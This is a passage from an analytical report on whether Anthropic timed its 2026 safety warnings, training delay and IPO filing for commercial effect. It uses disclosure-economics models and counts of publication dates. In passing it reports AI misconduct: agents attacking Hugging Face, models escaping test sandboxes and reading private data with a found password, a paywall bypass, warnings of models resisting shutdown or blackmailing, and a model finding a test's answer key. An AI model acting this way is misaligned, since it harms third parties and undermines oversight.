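| 9 June | | | Claude Fable 5 |
| By 10 June | | Amodei's essay on AI policy | |
| 12 September | | Amodei's first essay on pacing AI | |
| 22 September | | | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 26 October | Public S-1 | First account of the delayed training run | |
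| 5 November | | METR's review of Anthropic | |
| 9 November | | | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 19 November | First day of trading | | |
| 30 November | | Amodei's second essay on pacing, with another account of the delay | |

### The June papers

According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the May round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised, so it was somewhat smaller than it looked. Four days later, Anthropic announced its confidential S-1, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) noted that the company might now reach the stock market before its rival. Three days after that, Anthropic released *When AI builds itself*, a report that disclosed that Claude was writing most of the company's code and urged the world to keep the option of slowing down.

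Of all Anthropic's warnings that year, this report best fits the explanation that they were promotion. It came too late to influence the May round and more than five months before the IPO, but its timing was much better for selling a model, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 five days later. Its content could also help sell the model, since a programmer who learns that Claude writes Anthropic's software may well want to try the new version. No rule required Anthropic to publish the report or set the date.

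By 10 June Amodei had also published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which he compares governments to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. To show how fast AI is moving, he writes that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Anyone who argues that the law is too slow has to show that the technology is fast, so such a warning makes the product look good, whether or not its author intends that.

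OpenAI published a paper with a similar warning and filed its own draft IPO documents that month. Both companies may have given the warning to court investors, or because they noticed that their models had become much better at AI research. The dates can't separate these explanations, because both companies' models improved at about the same time as they prepared to list.

### The September essay

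In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry on 12 September to improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

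Amodei proposed three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is sensible policy, but it means the call for a slowdown required little sacrifice and so is weak evidence of sincerity.

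Recent events explain the essay's date fairly well. METR and Redwood Research published their findings on the Hugging Face attack 17 days earlier. Alberto adds in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had just brought fears about AI into the mainstream. He calls the timing "impeccable" and reports that some people read the essay as a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO, and others complained that pacing was nowhere near enough.

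Anthropic's commercial position at the time is harder to interpret. According to thezvi, it was losing ground to OpenAI in the third quarter because users disliked several of its Opus models and because GPT-6 Astra, released nine days before the essay, was impressive. A company that has fallen behind has a reason to want everyone to slow down. But Anthropic must have known that Opus 5.5, which thezvi later judged clearly the best model available, was nearly ready. Anthropic was therefore about to catch up, which weakens the case that Amodei wanted to freeze the race because it was behind.

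Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days later, which looks like the "scare, hype, release" routine that Marcus describes, but releases came every few weeks, so a gap that short would often arise by chance. The essay is also a poor advertisement for the model. Amodei's main example was an accident at OpenAI. Citing it might have won Anthropic some customers, but he added that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

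The essay also carried a political risk. Alberto recounts that President Trump rejected a slowdown. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a national security risk and barred it as a supplier, after the company refused to lift restrictions on military use of its models. Anthropic later warned investors that its public positions on safety could bring "political backlash". Starting another dispute with the president six weeks before publishing an S-1 was a strange way to prepare the market for a share sale.

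### What Anthropic told investors

The law requires risk factors, so their presence in the S-1 proves little, but Anthropic chose how strongly to word them. In the version Anthropic made public on 26 October, CBS News counted 93 pages of risks out of 335, or 28%. The share was 31% in the draft that Reuters saw in September, so it fell slightly even though Anthropic had added risks to the filing.

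Anthropic told investors that its models might resist being shut down or use blackmail to prevent it. It also warned that a model that helps to build its successor could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to test them properly. David Hsu, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, told CBS News that this differed from ordinary technology risk because Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that safety might not keep up.

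Those passages made the headlines, but thezvi, who read the filing closely, found that Anthropic mentions existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment, the problem of making a model want what its makers intend, as an ordinary engineering matter. He also thinks the company plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety. On his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would admit embedded evaluators, but that the rest of its pacing plan had to apply to the whole industry.

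The sharpest contrast concerns recursive self-improvement. In September, Amodei listed it first among his reasons for slowing down. thezvi writes that in the S-1, "closing the loop" in this way is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. The public heard mostly about the danger and investors mostly about the need, though both statements could be honest, since a company may think a process is dangerous and also think that it must not be the last to master it.

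All this counts against the idea that Anthropic uses fear to sell shares. So does its statement in the September draft, reported in Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*, that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, though it believed the market would reward reliable AI. A company with good evidence that its safety work brings in business would probably have given that evidence to investors. The filing raises the opposite suspicion, that Anthropic toned down its warnings for investors, though lawyers' caution could have had the same effect.

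Anthropic also had bad news to report before its IPO. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a Reuters report, describes four models that got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One of them found a stored password, took control of an outside company's system and read a person's private data. NDTV calls these failures previously undisclosed, but they had the same cause as the three breaches Anthropic announced in July, so some of the incidents are probably the same.

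Anthropic announced on a Sunday, the day before the filing, that Claude had bypassed a paywall to get voter counts from the state of Georgia. The counts were public totals, and the incident was minor. The timing would suit a company that wanted few people to notice, but a company that wanted every known incident on record before it published its S-1 would also have had reason to announce it then.

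### METR's review

On 5 November, two weeks before trading began, METR published a review of Anthropic based on the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. METR believed that help from AI was much of the reason.

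The review, by outsiders who could look at the data, supports the claim about acceleration in Amodei's September essay, at least for his own company. It is better evidence of whether his warning was true than of why he gave it when he did. An investor could also read METR's estimate as a growth forecast, and METR published it when Anthropic was limited in what it could say to promote its shares. But METR had its own reasons to publish promptly, and nothing public suggests that Anthropic chose the date.

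Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 four days later, ten days before its stock market debut. The company was still launching new products, whatever it had decided about training.

### One delay, described twice

Anthropic gave two public accounts of its decision to postpone pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model. It told investors in its S-1, and five weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) told the public in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The accounts almost certainly concern the same run, since both describe a delay of similar length to the next base model to protect it from theft. Any difference between them must therefore come from the date, the readers, the law or the company's choice of emphasis, which makes them the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the debate about timing.

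| | S-1, 26 October | Amodei's essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the delay | More than a month | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Reason | Safeguards against theft of model weights and intellectual property | Security of the model weights, and better alignment |
| Presented as | A risk to revenue and to the company's place in the race | A voluntary step to meet a higher standard |
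| Main readers | People deciding whether to buy shares | The public, lawmakers, customers and staff |
| Liability for a false statement | Buyers can sue without proving intent | An investor must prove that Amodei knew or was reckless |
| Related measures | Suspension of some hacking tests and of riskier training environments | Staff moves, restricted computing clusters, limits on using new models for research |

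The two accounts are compatible. "More than a month" and "at least six weeks" can both be true, and Amodei did not claim a much greater sacrifice in the essay than Anthropic had described in its S-1, where misstatements could lead to lawsuits. According to NDTV, Anthropic warned in the S-1 that pauses in training could leave it behind its competitors. Amodei relied on the same fact about competition in the essay, where he argued that six weeks is a lot to give up because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

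The stated reasons for the delay differ more. NDTV's report of the S-1 mentions only theft. Any company would protect its most valuable property, and investors would want it to. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from the essay in which alignment gets as much weight as security. Better alignment also benefits people outside the company, so the delay would seem more public-spirited to a reader of the essay than to a reader of the S-1. A company that delayed for both reasons could truthfully emphasize either one.

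Amodei also wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. That fits the S-1, where Anthropic linked the test failures to other measures. Still, the summer's incidents must have influenced the new standard somewhat, because in September Amodei had urged every lab to act as though the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

The essay gives far more detail about how Anthropic was using the time. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists the measures. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, some of them senior team leaders. It had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, had fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems, and was replacing outside software with its own. Scripps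 News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report, adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones.

Some headlines made the delay sound more dramatic than it was. By 26 October, Anthropic had decided not to begin a run planned for November, but it hadn't halted one already in progress.

### Why the filing came first

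The quiet-period rules partly explain the order of events. Before the sale, Anthropic had to disclose any delay that mattered to investors, and an essay in early November about a sacrifice for safety could have looked like an attempt to sell shares.

The rules don't explain why Amodei waited until 30 November. A cautious lawyer would have told him to wait until 14 December, 25 days after the debut, though a less cautious one might have let him publish the essay on 20 November. He had also published his September essay before the public filing, when the rules were at least as strict. The rules also allowed Anthropic to explain in the S-1 that it wanted better alignment, since a prospectus is the one document in which a company may openly make the case for its shares.

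This sequence does not fit well with the idea that Anthropic advertises its caution to investors. If Anthropic had believed that a sacrifice for safety would raise the share price, it would have described the delay that way before 19 November, when it was selling $81 billion of shares. Instead, it described the delay as a risk to revenue, and called it a sacrifice for safety only after it had received the money.

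A disappointed shareholder could make the opposite argument. People who bought on the first day had read about the delay, but not about Anthropic's plans to move more than 100 further staff to safety work and to extend the delay if it was dissatisfied with its progress in January. If thezvi read the S-1 correctly, it had led them to expect little pacing by Anthropic on its own. Eleven days later, Amodei described "voluntary and unilateral actions" and reminded readers that Anthropic had given up revenue many times for its mission.

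I think this complaint has some force, but less than it first appears to. The delay was the most expensive item, and Anthropic disclosed it before the sale. It may have decided on the staff moves later. Anthropic also hinted in the filing that it might act unusually. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes its claim to take a "different approach from that of a typical company". And thezvi points out that the founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so buyers knew they could not overrule a decision like this one.

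### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares were up about 7% on the morning the essay was published. They closed at $106.45, up 15.9%, according to ABC News. With the company worth around $1.3 trillion, the day's gain was nearly $200 billion. People who think that safety announcements are marketing could cite this gain as strong evidence.

But other things moved the price. Index funds have to buy shares in a large new company when their index adds it, regardless of what its chief executive publishes. They were a source of demand for Anthropic's shares in the weeks after the debut. They tend to buy near the close, because indexes use closing prices, and more than half of the gain on 30 November came after the morning.

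Scripps News reports that Anthropic's value reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading and then fell by about a third, while investors were selling AI shares in general. A 16% rise after such a fall could be a partial recovery.

By 30 November, the news of the delay was also five weeks old. Investors who had read the S-1 already knew about it and would have factored it into the price they paid. The new information that day was the firmer length of the delay, the staff moves, and the proposals for legislation, most of which would restrict Anthropic's business. News of the delay might have had a measurable effect on 26 October, but there was no public share price then.

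Anthropic gained nothing directly from the rise, because it had already sold its shares. A high share price does help it pay staff in stock and raise money later. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, but thezvi estimates that it has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Anthropic therefore has a lasting interest in a high share price, but no particular reason to prefer 30 November.

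### The other audience

The second essay is more likely aimed at lawmakers than investors, since much of it outlines a federal law. According to Mathur's summary, the law would have labs assess their models for risk before training them or using them internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block them. The law would also require embedded evaluators, limit recursive self-improvement and control the overall pace of development.

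Congress was then debating whether a federal law should override state AI laws (preemption), and a draft bill on the subject had leaked. Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. thezvi quotes the passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post notes that the six weeks would end at about the time the new Congress took office.

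If Amodei chose the date for its effect on Congress, the timing was strategic by this report's definition, but it wasn't hidden. People who want to influence a law publish their proposals while lawmakers are working on it. Announcing the delay also gave him an answer to the question of why a company that wants a speed limit doesn't slow down on its own.

Some of Amodei's proposals fit the charge of regulatory capture. A company that has just raised $81 billion can more easily afford auditors and embedded evaluators, and a limit on the pace of progress could help the leading labs stay ahead. Other parts of the plan would hurt Anthropic. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have obeyed every safety rule, although Anthropic's S-1 listed such lawsuits as a risk to its business. He also opposed broad preemption of state laws, which leaves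 Anthropic open to regulation by many states at once, something companies usually hate.

People who worry most about AI thought Amodei had asked for too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, calls the essay a step in the right direction. But he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and therefore an agreement with China, which Amodei barely discusses. Thezvi supports most of the proposals but doubts that audits will have much force. He says that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it follows in practice. If he is right, Anthropic has written separately for the law and for other readers at least twice, counting the S-1 and the essay.

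### A long record of warnings

The best general defence of Amodei is that he was warning about AI long before he had shares to sell. He was working on its risks by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, and testified to the US Senate about them in 2023. In 2025 he predicted that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and campaigned against a ten-year ban on state regulation. In January 2026 he published the essay "The Adolescence of Technology". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings.

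The record makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fears for the IPO, but it is less useful for judging whether he timed their publication. The January essay appeared 17 days before Anthropic closed its $30 billion round, but Anthropic raises money so often that almost anything he publishes will appear close to a round.

Amodei told Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* in 2025 that he wanted to speak "more forcefully, more publicly" as powerful systems came closer. If that is why his warnings have become more frequent, they would rise along with Anthropic's valuation even if nobody planned it, because more capable models both frighten him and make his company worth more. An increase in his warnings as the IPO approached therefore doesn't by itself show that one caused the other.

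An earlier delay is better evidence, because Anthropic appears to have made little use of it. In February 2025 its safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to go on sale, might help people make biological weapons. He was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and competitors were rushing out their own models. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which follows a Bloomberg article, he ordered more tests. After almost a week the safety staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

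Amodei called that decision painful. The account comes largely from people with an interest in telling it, and the delay lasted only a few days. But Infobae reported it in June, months after the funding round, and a company that wanted to impress investors with its caution would have publicized the delay in February.

### The missing date

Everything said so far assumes that Anthropic had planned to start the run in November, which outsiders cannot check. A reader named Archimedes asked under StanislavKrym's post whether the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and be spending the next weeks on the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. A lab can present an ordinary gap in its schedule as a pause by announcing that it had meant to start sooner.

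If the delay from November into January was exactly six weeks, the dates Anthropic has given imply an original start date of 20 November or later. If Anthropic had planned to start earlier in November, the delay was longer and Amodei understated it.

Anthropic might also have preferred to begin a large run in January simply because it was waiting for more chips. Hindustan Times reports that the company was renting computing from SpaceX at about $3.1 billion a month and expected to have the full capacity in December. No public evidence connects the run to those chips, though. Even during an unplanned wait, Anthropic could have used its existing computers to serve customers or improve current models. A real delay would therefore lose the company less than six weeks' worth of computing.

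Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the delay. It first disclosed the delay in an S-1, as bad news, when it had every reason to present its prospects as favourably as the law allowed, and it had little to gain by giving investors a false reason to pay less for its shares. Liability to investors is a weaker safeguard here than usual, because anyone who paid less on account of an invented delay would have lost nothing.

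The other is the number of people who would know. The staff moves involve more than 100 of about 5,300 employees, including some who would have worked on the run. Commenters under StanislavKrym's post argued that someone would expose a false claim, and that Anthropic would be giving up its reputation for a small gain. Moving senior people from building models to safety work is also a sacrifice, and probably a better sign of sincerity than the six weeks. The security repairs are a weaker sign, because any software company that found 18,000 flaws in its systems would want to fix them.

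With an employee's access, the embedded evaluators could settle the matter by looking up the planned start date in the company's training schedule. Amodei says they have begun work, but thezvi reports that the labs are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A lab would probably want to keep the schedule for its next flagship model secret too.

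## Do the dates cluster? Economic models and a count

Anthropic's training schedule is private, but the dates of its releases, funding rounds and publications are public. Anyone can count how often these dates fall close together and compare the count with what chance would produce. Economists also have models of when a self-interested company publishes good and bad news, which help show what strategic timing would look like.

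### Why silence counts as bad news

Suppose a lab has finished a safety test. If the lab publishes the result, investors will value it at between zero and $100 billion. Before seeing the result, they consider every value in that range equally likely. The lab can publish the result or keep quiet, but can't lie about it.

If all such labs kept quiet, investors would value each at the average, $50 billion. Any lab worth more than that would gain by publishing. The labs still silent would then be worth $25 billion on average, so those worth between $25 billion and $50 billion would publish too. Each round lowers the average value of the silent labs, until only the least valuable lab has no reason to publish. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently worked out versions of this argument in the early 1980s. It implies that companies will disclose almost everything even if no law requires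 it, because investors treat silence as the worst possible news.

Robert Verrecchia's explanation for why companies keep secrets is that publishing costs them money, for instance because rivals learn something useful. If publishing costs $10 billion, a lab worth $20 billion is left with $10 billion. If it stays silent, investors value it at the average for labs worth less than $20 billion, which in this example is also $10 billion. A lab therefore publishes only if it is worth more than $20 billion.

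Ronald Dye's explanation is that outsiders don't know whether a company has anything to report. Suppose one lab in four hasn't run the test. Labs with a result worth less than about $33 billion can then hide among the labs that have no result. The labs hiding a result and the labs without one are equal in number, with average values of about $17 billion and $50 billion respectively, so investors value a silent lab at about $33 billion. A lab with a result worth less than that gains nothing by publishing it.

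Dye's model fits incidents well, because outsiders rarely know whether a lab's AI model has broken into something. It fits system cards less well, because people assume that a lab tests its models before selling them. Grossman and Milgrom's argument implies that customers should have assumed the worst when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, but there is little sign that they did. The argument works only if people notice that information is missing and care about it.

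Applying the models also requires judging which news is good. If investors count an AI's skill at hacking as good news, the models predict the pattern critics allege, in which labs publish impressive dangers early and embarrassing failures late. A lab could follow this pattern without exaggerating anything.

### Why bad news comes in bunches

*Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) adds outside news, such as a report on the whole industry. A company can't take back what it has published, so it gives up the chance to benefit from good outside news by publishing early.

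To continue the example with invented figures, suppose a lab knows it is worth $40 billion, while investors value silent labs at $35 billion. Next month a government report on AI will change that valuation of silent labs to $54 billion if it is favourable and $12 billion if it isn't, with equal odds. If the lab publishes now, it will be valued at $40 billion in either case. If it waits, it is undervalued by $5 billion for a month, but it can then stay silent after a good report and be valued at $54 billion, or publish after a bad one and be valued at $40 billion. The average is $47 billion, so a lab that cares about more than the next month waits.

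Other labs in a similar position reason the same way, so several will publish right after a bad report and few after a good one. Acharya says there can be an "information blackout" before the outside news, in which companies disclose nothing voluntarily. According to the paper's abstract, announcements bunch only if companies were free to publish before the outside news arrived, as AI labs usually are.

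Evidence from ordinary companies fits the model fairly well. Acharya and colleagues, in a 2009 draft, call it "well known" that firms appear to delay bad news. They also cite studies in which profit warnings cluster within an industry and companies issue them sooner when market conditions are poor, while good news does not cluster. Individual share prices also follow the market more closely in sharp falls than in rises, but a recession that hurts every company would also make prices fall together. The model can explain these patterns, but showing that managers deliberately waited would require evidence of what they knew and when.

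The AI labs' announcements clustered in a similar way in 2026. In the 16 days from 21 July to 5 August, OpenAI made two announcements about break-ins by its models, and Anthropic and Meta made one each. The mechanism was different, though, because the economic model describes companies that already know their bad news, and Anthropic looked for its breaches only after OpenAI's announcement. Google probably knew of its own breaches by the end of July but kept quiet, contrary to the economic model's prediction. It may have expected outsiders to keep assuming it had nothing to report.

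People also suspect companies of releasing bad news on Fridays, when fewer investors and reporters are paying attention. Anthropic published its June 2025 blackmail study on a Friday, and did the same with its March 2026 report that Claude had found a test's answer key. Friday is a poor choice for a lab that wants publicity, but two examples are far too few to show a habit, since one working day in five is a Friday.

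### Why rival labs release models together

Competition can also determine when a lab releases a model. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi 2026, not peer-reviewed) models two labs whose products become better and safer with more development time. The lab that releases first gets more than half of the market, so each wants to release just before the other. Both end up releasing at the same time, much earlier than a lab without a rival would. In a worked example where the first lab to release takes 70% of the market, a lab without a rival would release after 2.4 units of time, and two competing labs would release after 0.38.

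If the model is right, the release date is often the most commercially motivated one, and the safety report comes out with it. Qi also suggests that a lab with an unusually good model may publish a research paper before selling anything, because a weaker lab would lose too much by revealing its abilities without immediately winning customers. That would give the stronger lab a commercial reason to publish impressive findings shortly before a launch.

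Little evidence supports the model. Qi says that four labs released frontier models within six days in November 2025, but the dates in the paper run from 12 to 24 November. The earlier examples of clustering span a year, from March 2023 to March 2024. The paper doesn't examine the dates of safety publications, and no published study appears to have tested whether those cluster around releases or funding rounds.

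### How much of the year is near an event

A critic who notices that a warning came out near a launch needs to know how often a random date would also fall near one. The coverage fraction measures this as the share of days in a period that are within a set number of days of a release or financing event. If the share of alarming publications that fall near these events is much higher than the coverage fraction, the publications cluster.

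The counts below are this report's own and cover Anthropic from 1 January to 30 November 2026, a period of 334 days. A first list has eight releases, on 5 February, 7 April, 9 June, 24 July, 1, 22 and 28 September, and 9 November, counting the announcement of Mythos Preview as a release. Each release day and the seven days on either side make a 15-day window, so eight windows would cover 120 days if none overlapped. The windows around 22 and 28 September share nine days, so the total is 111 days, or 33% of the period.

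Adding five financing events raises the figure to 154 days, or 46%. The events are the closing of the February round, the announcement of the May round, the notice of the draft S-1, the public S-1 and the first day of trading.

The first list omits Sonnet 4.6, from 17 February, and Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released on 28 May, the day it announced its $65 billion round. It also omits Haiku 5.5, which the count dates to 7 October, when Willison wrote about it. With these three added, releases alone cover 43% of the period, and releases and financing events together cover half.

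| Events counted | Days on either side | Days covered | Coverage fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight releases | 7 | 111 | 33% |
| Eight releases and five financing events | 7 | 154 | 46% |
| Eleven releases | 7 | 144 | 43% |
| Eleven releases and five financing events | 3 | 99 | 30% |
| Eleven releases and five financing events | 7 | 168 | 50% |
| Eleven releases and five financing events | 11 | 218 | 65% |
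| Eleven releases and five financing events | 14 | 245 | 73% |

Even the longer list lacks dates for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5. Each could add up to 15 days to those within a week of a launch or financing event, which would raise their share from 50% to as much as 59%. An Anthropic warning published on a random day would therefore fall within a week of such an event about half the time, so it is not surprising when a critic finds one that did.

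The promotion explanation predicts more narrowly that warnings come just before a launch or with it. Release days and the seven days before each cover 86 days, or 26%. A test using only these days would be stricter, because fewer publications would qualify by chance.

OpenAI released models even more often in the autumn. It had five known release dates from September to November, and at least 62 of those 91 days, or 68%, fell within a week of one. Anything it published on a random day in those months would therefore probably look well timed.

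### Counting the publications

The test also needs a list of safety publications, compiled under a rule fixed before anyone looks at the dates. A workable rule would include every research post, incident report or essay by the lab or its chief executive whose title or summary is about harm from AI or ways to prevent it. A publication would count as alarming if its title or summary reports that a model did or could do something harmful, and as not alarming if it presents a tool, method or remedy. One person should classify the publications without seeing the dates, and another should add the dates afterwards.

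The rule has to exclude system cards. Suppose a lab publishes ten stand-alone studies and five fall near an event, the number expected by chance if half of all days count as near an event. Adding eleven system cards, which come out on release days, gives 16 of 21 near an event, or 76%. A share that high would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the lab would seem to be timing its research even though the system cards accounted for the entire excess.

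Reports that follow their own schedule need separate treatment. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls for a Risk Report every three to six months, in addition to the model cards. This determines roughly when each report comes out, but Anthropic chooses the exact date.

A full count isn't possible with the lists used here. The pages of Anthropic's alignment team and its *Frontier Red Team* give totals of 51 and 38 articles but don't date them all. Plushcap's *Anthropic Blog*, a third-party index, lists 19 posts for February 2026 but none for July or August, when Anthropic released Opus 5 and disclosed three breaches, so a gap in the index doesn't mean that Anthropic stopped publishing. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* shows no dates beside its posts, so there is no matching count for OpenAI. The partial count below illustrates the method but doesn't establish whether Anthropic's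 warnings cluster.

The record of Anthropic's research posts does seem complete from 22 April to 27 May 2026, because a dated feed and an archived copy of Anthropic's *Research* page list the same ten posts. Most of them, such as a survey of social scientists, have nothing to do with harm. The three that meet the rule are a new version of the testing tool Petri on 7 May, the study of how Anthropic had trained Claude to stop blackmailing on 8 May, and an update on Project Glasswing on 22 May. None counts as alarming by its title and summary.

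The Glasswing update came six days before Opus 4.8 and the funding announcement, and the other two publications were more than a week from any listed event. So one of three publications was near an event, compared with 7 of the 36 days (19%). But the release date of Opus 4.7 is missing, and if Anthropic released it in the first two weeks of May, all three publications were near an event.

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* has a longer list, but it gives only months. It shows 19 posts from January to July 2026.

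| Month in 2026 | Posts | Alarming posts | Days within a week of a listed release |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 | 0 | 3 of 31 |
| February | 2 | 0 | 24 of 28 |
| March | 5 | 0 | 1 of 31 |
| April | 4 | 1 | 14 of 30 |
| May | 3 | 0 | 11 of 31 |
| June | 1 | 0 | 16 of 30 |
| July | 2 | 1 | 15 of 31 |

The team published most in March, when almost no day was near a release. If each of the 19 posts had come out on a random day of its month, six or seven (about 34%) would have fallen within a week of a release. Across the whole period, 40% of days were that close to one. Anthropic therefore doesn't seem to have saved its alignment research for the busiest months for releases, although it could still have picked convenient days within a month.

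Only two of the 19 are clearly alarming. In April the team reported that groups of AI agents were less aligned than single agents, and in July it published *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. A less strict coder might also count a study of how to sabotage the training of a safeguard and one on the blind spots of AI monitors. Most of the rest are about tools and training methods that newspapers rarely cover, so someone who learns about safety research from the news will think a much larger share of it is alarming.

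The shortage of alarming publications also makes clustering hard to detect. Suppose 50% of them would fall near an event by chance, and the true figure is 70%. Even with an excess that large, an analyst would need about 40 alarming publications for a good chance of detecting it. At the blog's rate of two in seven months, collecting 40 would take more than a decade. Adding essays, incident reports and other teams' research would shorten the wait, but a single year at one lab may never provide enough.

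### Choosing the examples and the window

techtrenches.dev, the engineer's blog that has followed Anthropic's promises, claims that in 2026 each of the company's warnings landed next to a launch or a financing event, and that the calendar keeps putting "the fear and the fundraising in the same week". It lists five warnings from that year. Two of them, the announcement of Mythos Preview and the public S-1, are themselves events on the list, so they were certain to match.

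The other three are the June report on AI that builds AI and Amodei's two essays on pacing. Only the June report came within a week of an event. The first essay appeared 11 days after one release and 10 days before another, and the second appeared 11 days after trading began. Chance alone would put one or two of the three within a week of an event.

All three match if the window is 11 days on either side. But that wide a window puts every day from 21 August to 30 November near an event, so Amodei's two autumn essays would have matched on any day he chose that autumn. Three dates chosen at random from the whole period would all match about 28% of the time.

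The list also leaves out warnings that didn't fit the pattern. Amodei's essay of January 2026 came 10 days before the nearest event, and the report on the answer key came 17 days after one. Such omissions can happen without dishonesty, because critics remember warnings from launch weeks more readily than those from ordinary weeks.

Critics can also choose which kinds of event to count. techtrenches.dev points out that OpenAI published its own call for limits on superintelligence on 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay and the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. OpenAI's most recent flagship release was 13 days old by then, so the call fell outside a one-week window around releases, but it would count as a match if anniversaries were included. If rivals' launches, conferences and elections were included as well, few dates would fall outside a window.

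To use the dates as evidence about Anthropic's conduct, rather than about how often the company has something to sell, the blog would need to prove that someone timed the warnings. It concedes that it can't and says it doesn't need to.

### What a cluster would say about motive

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a useful comparison because it tests models but doesn't sell them. Its red team, the staff who probe models for weaknesses, published four posts on AISI's *Blog*, on 27 April, 21 July, 23 July and 28 September 2026. Three of the four appeared within a week of an Anthropic release, and the 28 September post, about simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra, appeared on the same day as one. Four posts are too few to establish a pattern, but the institute had no commercial reason to choose those dates. Anyone who studies new models will tend to publish soon after they are released.

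The same is true inside the labs, so a cluster after releases would be weak evidence of promotion, and a cluster just before them would be somewhat better evidence. Even then, opposite motives could produce the same dates. A lab might publish in launch week because reporters are paying attention and it wants people to take the danger seriously, or because the launch will distract reporters from the publication.

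The lack of a cluster wouldn't clear a lab either, since it may be timing its publications for an audience other than customers and investors. Willison quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results visceral enough to make the risk seem real to people who had never thought about it. The remark is direct evidence of a wish to persuade, which dates alone can't provide, but it concerns the choice of experiment rather than the publication date. If Anthropic also chose the date with policymakers in mind, a count based on launches and funding rounds would miss it unless the count also included hearings and votes.

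## What the timing does to public trust

Few people will ever compare the dates of safety studies and model releases. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that only 51% of American adults had heard of Claude. But people do have opinions of the AI companies and of the dangers those companies describe, and pollsters have measured both.

### What the surveys measured

Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 74% of Americans polled in September said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies. The pollster's own release, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), leads with the 73% who were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. At least 47% of respondents must therefore distrust these leaders and also be concerned about a danger the leaders themselves warn about.

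This fits poorly with the idea that suspicion makes people dismiss warnings. People may have got their fears elsewhere, such as from the researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic or news of the attack on Hugging Face. Distrust can also increase fear, since a person who thinks a company is careless has more reason to worry about its products.

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September. Most respondents (69%) had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 55% thought slower development would be good, while 13% thought it would be bad.

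Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) comes closest to asking about motive. Verasight asked whom the AI companies' proposed regulations were mainly designed to benefit. Among people who had a view, 64% chose "primarily designed to benefit the companies" and 14% chose the public. The first answer also mentioned shaping the rules, so it resembles Sacks's charge of regulatory capture.

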